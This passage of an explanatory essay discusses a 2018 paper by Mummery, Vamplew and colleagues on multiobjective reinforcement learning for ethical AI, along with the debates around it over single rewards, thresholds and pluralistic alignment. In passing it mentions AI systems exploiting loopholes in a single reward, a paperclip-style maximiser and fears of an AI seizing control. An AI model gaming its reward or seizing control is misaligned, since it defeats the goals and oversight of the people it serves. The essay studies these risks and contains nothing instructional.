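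In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single reward that depends only on the present situation cannot express most tasks with several objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) had earlier addressed a related dispute over whether maximising a single reward can account for intelligence in general. So there are good reasons to keep the scores separate for a robot that makes thousands of linked decisions, although the single non-linear score does just as well for a one-off choice among three options.

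### The coin flip

Another objection is that C isn't the best option, even if the scores are kept separate. Suppose the robot flips a coin, insisting on every dose if it lands heads and leaving the patient alone if it lands tails. On average it gets 0.75 for compliance and 0.5 for autonomy. C gets 0.7 and 0.5, so the coin flip has better average scores. Roijers and colleagues show that an agent can always do at least as well on average as any option in a dent by randomly mixing strategies that linear weighting can find.

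One objection is that no individual patient gets the average result. Half the patients would have no say in their treatment, and the other half would miss half their doses. Roijers and colleagues themselves note that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026), which Vamplew co-wrote, explains the distinction behind this answer. A utility function can be applied to the average of the outcomes, or to each outcome before averaging. Averaging first suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its overall power use and speed, while averaging last suits a patient who will go through a treatment only once. The two methods always give the same result with a weighted sum, but can differ with a non-linear function. By the score used above, the coin flip's average outcome is worth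 5.75, slightly more than C's 5.7. But its two possible outcomes are worth 1.0 and 5.5, which average only 3.25, so C is much the better choice for someone who cares about each patient.

This answer does not fit MOMEU very well. MOMEU averages each objective before applying its non-linear rule, so it is the method that favours the coin flip. Designers could forbid the robot to flip coins, but the problem can arise without a coin flip. Half the patients might obey a talking pill dispenser because it frightens them, while the other half ignore it. The dispenser could have exactly the same averages as the coin flip, and the threshold rule would then rank it above C. To protect individual patients, the designer has to apply the non-linear score to each outcome before averaging. That is ordinary MEU with a non-linear utility function, so the best reply to the coin-flip objection strengthens the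 first objection.

Mertens and colleagues think neither method is enough. In their example, three workers at a small company share three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose in one day can injure a worker immediately, while moderate doses over a month and small doses over years each do a different kind of harm. A responsible employer has to monitor all of these together, but existing methods handle only one timescale at a time. The care robot has a similar problem. Missed doses of medication may matter mainly as a total over several weeks, while being forced to take a pill is a wrong each time it happens. Separate scores would help a designer treat the two differently, which the 2018 formula doesn't yet do.

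### Who sets the threshold?

Whichever formula the robot uses, someone has to make autonomy one of its objectives and decide how to measure it and how much is enough. A small change in that threshold can change the robot's choice. At 0, the robot again insists on every dose. Above 0 and up to 0.5, it chooses C, but at 0.6 it chooses B and the patient misses half the doses.

Hayes and colleagues object that when engineers write a single reward function, they guess at the preferences of the people who ought to be deciding, such as a government that manages a reservoir. Separate objectives can help. Roijers and colleagues imagine planners considering a railway line that would spoil a view. The planners would struggle to say in advance what the view is worth, but would find it much easier to look at several routes and pick one. A hospital could likewise look at A, B and C before committing to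 any number. This only works if the robot's designers bring the options back to someone who can choose. If the designers fix a threshold in the factory, they are still making the decision themselves, just as they would be if they set a weight.

Non-linear rules do not remove disagreements about value either. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) makes this point about total wellbeing, average wellbeing and the avoidance of suffering, which can conflict when a policy affects how many people will exist. Trading total against average wellbeing at a fixed rate may seem sensible for today's population but give absurd results for a much larger one. More complicated trade-offs have a version of the same problem, because someone still has to decide how much of one good makes up for a loss of another. In the care robot's case, the patient, the nurses and the manufacturer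 could each answer differently.

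## How did she join the AI work, and what followed from it?

No known public account explains how Mummery came to write about AI, so the best evidence is the 2018 article. The preprint lists the first four authors, Peter Vamplew, Richard Dazeley, Cameron Foale and Sally Firmin, under the Federation Learning Agents Group, a computing group at Federation University. It lists Mummery last, under the Faculty of Education and Arts. The journal, *Ethics and Information Technology*, received the manuscript in December 2016, around the time her book on radical democracy came out, and accepted it in July 2017.

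The article has no statement of who wrote what, and the order of the names doesn't help much, because the last author is the head of the laboratory in some fields and the person who contributed least in others.

### Vamplew and his field

According to Federation University's *Professor Peter Vamplew*, Vamplew taught computing at the University of Tasmania before moving to Ballarat as a senior lecturer in 2005, and became a professor in 2023. Mummery was lecturing at Ballarat in 2005, so the two had worked at the same university for about eleven years when the group submitted the article. This doesn't show when they met or who approached whom.

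Vamplew's field is multiobjective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a separate reward for each thing its designers care about instead of a single reward. In Federation University's *Safety in the spotlight as AI booms*, he gives the example of a self-driving car told only to arrive as quickly as possible, which would break the speed limit and waste fuel.

He also recalls there how this work led him to AI safety. In 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research on AI's effects on society. Vamplew was then working on systems that balance several goals. He and his collaborators realised that such a system would be less likely to exploit a loophole in one goal, because doing so would lower its scores on the others. This does not explain why a philosopher joined the computing group, and Dazeley is the only collaborator the university's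 article names.

### Her philosophy and the article

Little in the 2018 article is recognisably Mummery's. The only moral theories it covers are utilitarian and duty-based, and none of her books is about either. It cites none of her own work and nothing by Derrida or Mouffe.

The overlap between some of the article's themes and Mummery's earlier work is poor evidence of who wrote which passages. The article treats human values as plural, often in conflict and liable to change, and Mummery had been writing about disagreement in democracies for more than a decade. But conflicting objectives are also the starting point of Vamplew's field, and the earlier survey that he and Dazeley co-wrote with Roijers already dealt with people who can't say in advance how they would trade one objective against another. The computing authors could therefore have written these passages without her. Mummery could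 also have written the passages on utilitarianism and duty, since a philosophy lecturer would know both theories well.

The article's approach also differs greatly from radical democracy. In the article, a designer chooses the objectives and the rule for trading them off, and the machine applies that rule. Radical democrats want the people affected to be able to challenge the list of objectives too. For example, a patient with a care robot might object that neither treatment compliance nor autonomy covers her privacy at home. Separate scores would make it easier to add privacy, but she would still need some way to make the designer do it. The losing side in a democracy can also organise, object and try again next year, and a machine's trade-off between two scores has no equivalent to this.

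### Is one reward enough?

Three of the computing authors later challenged some of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, by which they meant a single number, or "scalar". Their example was an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To earn more points, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand the tides, persuade people to help and even build a pebble-collecting corporation.

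Silver and colleagues knew that other researchers worked with several objectives, but regarded this as a special case that a solution to the general problem would cover. Sutton had been blunter in 2015, saying after a presentation on multiobjective reinforcement learning that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

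In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. They doubt that it could account for the most sophisticated uses of language, because a speaker may want to persuade someone while also keeping their trust. This example is not convincing, because one long-term goal can lead to both. A shopkeeper who cares only about lifetime profit has a reason to persuade her customers and to keep their trust.

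Their biological evidence is better. Animals have several drives that work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. The brain may convert these drives to something like a common scale, but their relative weights keep changing, since food matters more to a hungry animal. However, Vamplew and colleagues also say that evolution optimises for one thing, reproductive success. If one measure was enough to produce animals with many drives, perhaps one reward could do the same for a machine. They reply that the machine would have to modify its own internal structure, so it is more practical to design it with several objectives from the start. This is sensible engineering advice, but it partly concedes the point, because Silver and colleagues were arguing about what is possible.

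Each side also says its own approach is the general one. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a list of rewards can have just one item, which makes the single reward a special case. But an agent with a longer list still has to choose, usually with a utility function that turns the list into one number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept this, but say their approach differs because the agent does the conversion itself, after it has seen the separate rewards.

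This affects how quickly the agent learns. Suppose a robot must keep its total safety score above a set level and then do as much work as possible. Its safety total may pass that level and later fall below it, so nobody can work out a single reward for following the rule until the task is over. The robot would get zero at every step before the last and have little information about which steps had helped. With separate rewards, it learns something at each step. Slow learning is a practical drawback of the single reward, but Vamplew and colleagues admit that it does not directly contradict the claim that reward is enough.

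The safety argument is that relying on a single reward may be a reckless way to produce general intelligence, even if it works. The pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip machine that writers on AI risk warn about, yet Silver and colleagues present its resourcefulness as a good thing.

Scoring objectives separately offers some protection when an AI system faces an unfamiliar trade-off. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. The system recognises it as an animal, but has never had to weigh animal safety against human safety, damage to products and output. Because it scores these separately, it can detect that the trade-off is new, and call a responsible person or shut down. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report afterwards what it did. The safeguard only covers what the designers set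 the system up to measure, so if they never thought about animals, it would give no warning.

One reader of the online summary asked what the approach offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into several channels. Vamplew answered that a suitable single reward is very hard to specify, and repeated the earlier points about trade-offs and changing values. He wrote that if developers build general AI by reinforcement learning, a multiobjective approach is essential for there to be "any chance" of alignment. That is too strong, since a carefully designed single score can sometimes give the same result. A multiobjective approach also usually needs more computing power than a single-reward one, and researchers have studied it much less. The three authors estimated that it made up under 1% of research on reinforcement learning.

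A more modest version of Vamplew's case is easier to defend. Even if a single reward can represent the behaviour people want, writing that reward may require knowing the right trade-offs in advance, as Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) summarise it in *Alignment by Socialization*.

Some researchers who train language models now combine the two approaches. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) describes a system that predicts separate scores for different aims and combines them into one number for training. It also cites LLaMA-2 Chat, a chatbot whose developers balanced two reward models. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* says that using a single reward causes an "alignment tax", in which making a model safer also makes it less helpful or worse at reasoning. These similarities to the 2018 article do not show that the article influenced this later work.

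### From many values to many people

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues start from the 2018 article Mummery co-wrote and ask how an AI system could serve people who disagree with one another, an aim known as pluralistic alignment. This question is closer to her political interests than the 2018 article was.

One method they discuss treats each person's satisfaction as a separate objective and gives extra weight to whoever does worst. Suppose one housing plan scores 9, 8 and 1 for three residents, and another scores 6, 5 and 4. The first has the higher total, 18 against 15. The "generalised Gini" function sorts each plan's scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest score the largest weight. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are:

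- First plan: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.9
- Second plan: 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.5

The second plan therefore wins. An alternative, Nash social welfare, multiplies the scores and takes a root of the product. Its advantage is that the ranking stays the same if one resident marks the plans out of 100 and the others out of 10.

A system could also learn many possible strategies and let people choose one by consultation or a vote. Vamplew and colleagues warn that this takes time and has the known problems of voting systems. But they also warn that a formula fixed in advance may reflect average preferences and neglect minorities. Radical democrats would share that worry, and would also worry that these methods need a list of the people affected before they can start. If the housing plan's designers list only current residents, people waiting for a flat get no score.

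The technical limits are also considerable. Most algorithms work efficiently only with a few objectives, and most research considers just two to four. Representing one standard theory of basic human values would take ten, and a method with one objective per person could take thousands. Suitable data are also scarce. The most promising collection of human feedback they discuss is entirely in English and comes from online workers.

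In *Adaptive Alignment* (2024), Harland, Vamplew and colleagues propose an agent that adjusts to its user. It learns a range of strategies in advance, starts with a default, and switches to another if the user seems displeased, judging by reactions such as facial expressions. People don't have to rate everything the agent does, but the process is very different from public deliberation, because the user gives no reasons and nobody else hears the complaint. The agent also has to get something wrong before it can correct itself, so Harland and colleagues recommend that it explain its mistakes and, where appropriate, make amends.

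*Adaptive Alignment* calls the need for multiobjective approaches "well established" and cites three works, including the 2018 article. Vamplew co-wrote *Adaptive Alignment* and two of the three works, so the citations are better evidence that his research programme continued than that others had accepted its central claim. The programme also attracted outside money. Vamplew's university profile lists a $126,500 grant from Founders Pledge, a charitable initiative, to him, Foale and Dazeley for 2023 to 2026.

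The 2018 article is Mummery's only known publication on AI. She did not co-write the 2021 reply, its online summary or either of the 2024 papers. This is weak evidence of how much she contributed to the 2018 article. Firmin, who belonged to the computing group, did not co-write any of the four either.

### How researchers used the article in 2026

Brennan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cite the 2018 article for the idea of giving an agent more than one objective. They point out that the agent still needs a way to choose between its objectives when they conflict. In their model, many copies of an agent each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one choice, and only the copies that made it reproduce.

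Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and good conduct 20% of the time. A copy that always pursues the task is right 80% of the time, but if every copy does so, they all die out the first time the environment rewards good conduct. The population survives, and grows fastest in the long run, if 80% of the copies pursue the task and 20% choose good conduct, even though the copies are then right only 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

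Brennan and colleagues also give a new reason to distrust fixed weights. If the task has any positive weight, the agent will choose it almost every time once it is valuable enough, even in situations where people never reward that choice. An agent that learns from people's rewards eventually matches the trade-offs they reward, although later training that rewards only the task can undo this. An absolute prohibition, even a mistaken one, would survive such training. The results come from an idealised model and experiments with small neural networks, so they may not hold for large language models. A version of the designer problem also remains, because a badly designed environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct.

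Jha and colleagues cite the 2018 article only in their history of the phrase "AI alignment", but their argument is also relevant to it, because the different aims that researchers call alignment can conflict. For example, reducing a chatbot's false statements helps limit misinformation but also makes the system more competent, which may worry people who fear that a future AI will seize control. Separate scores would not settle this dispute, because the two groups disagree about what the system should be like. Jha and colleagues complain that talk of "alignment" can make such moral disagreements look purely technical, and Mouffe has a similar complaint about calling a consensus "rational".
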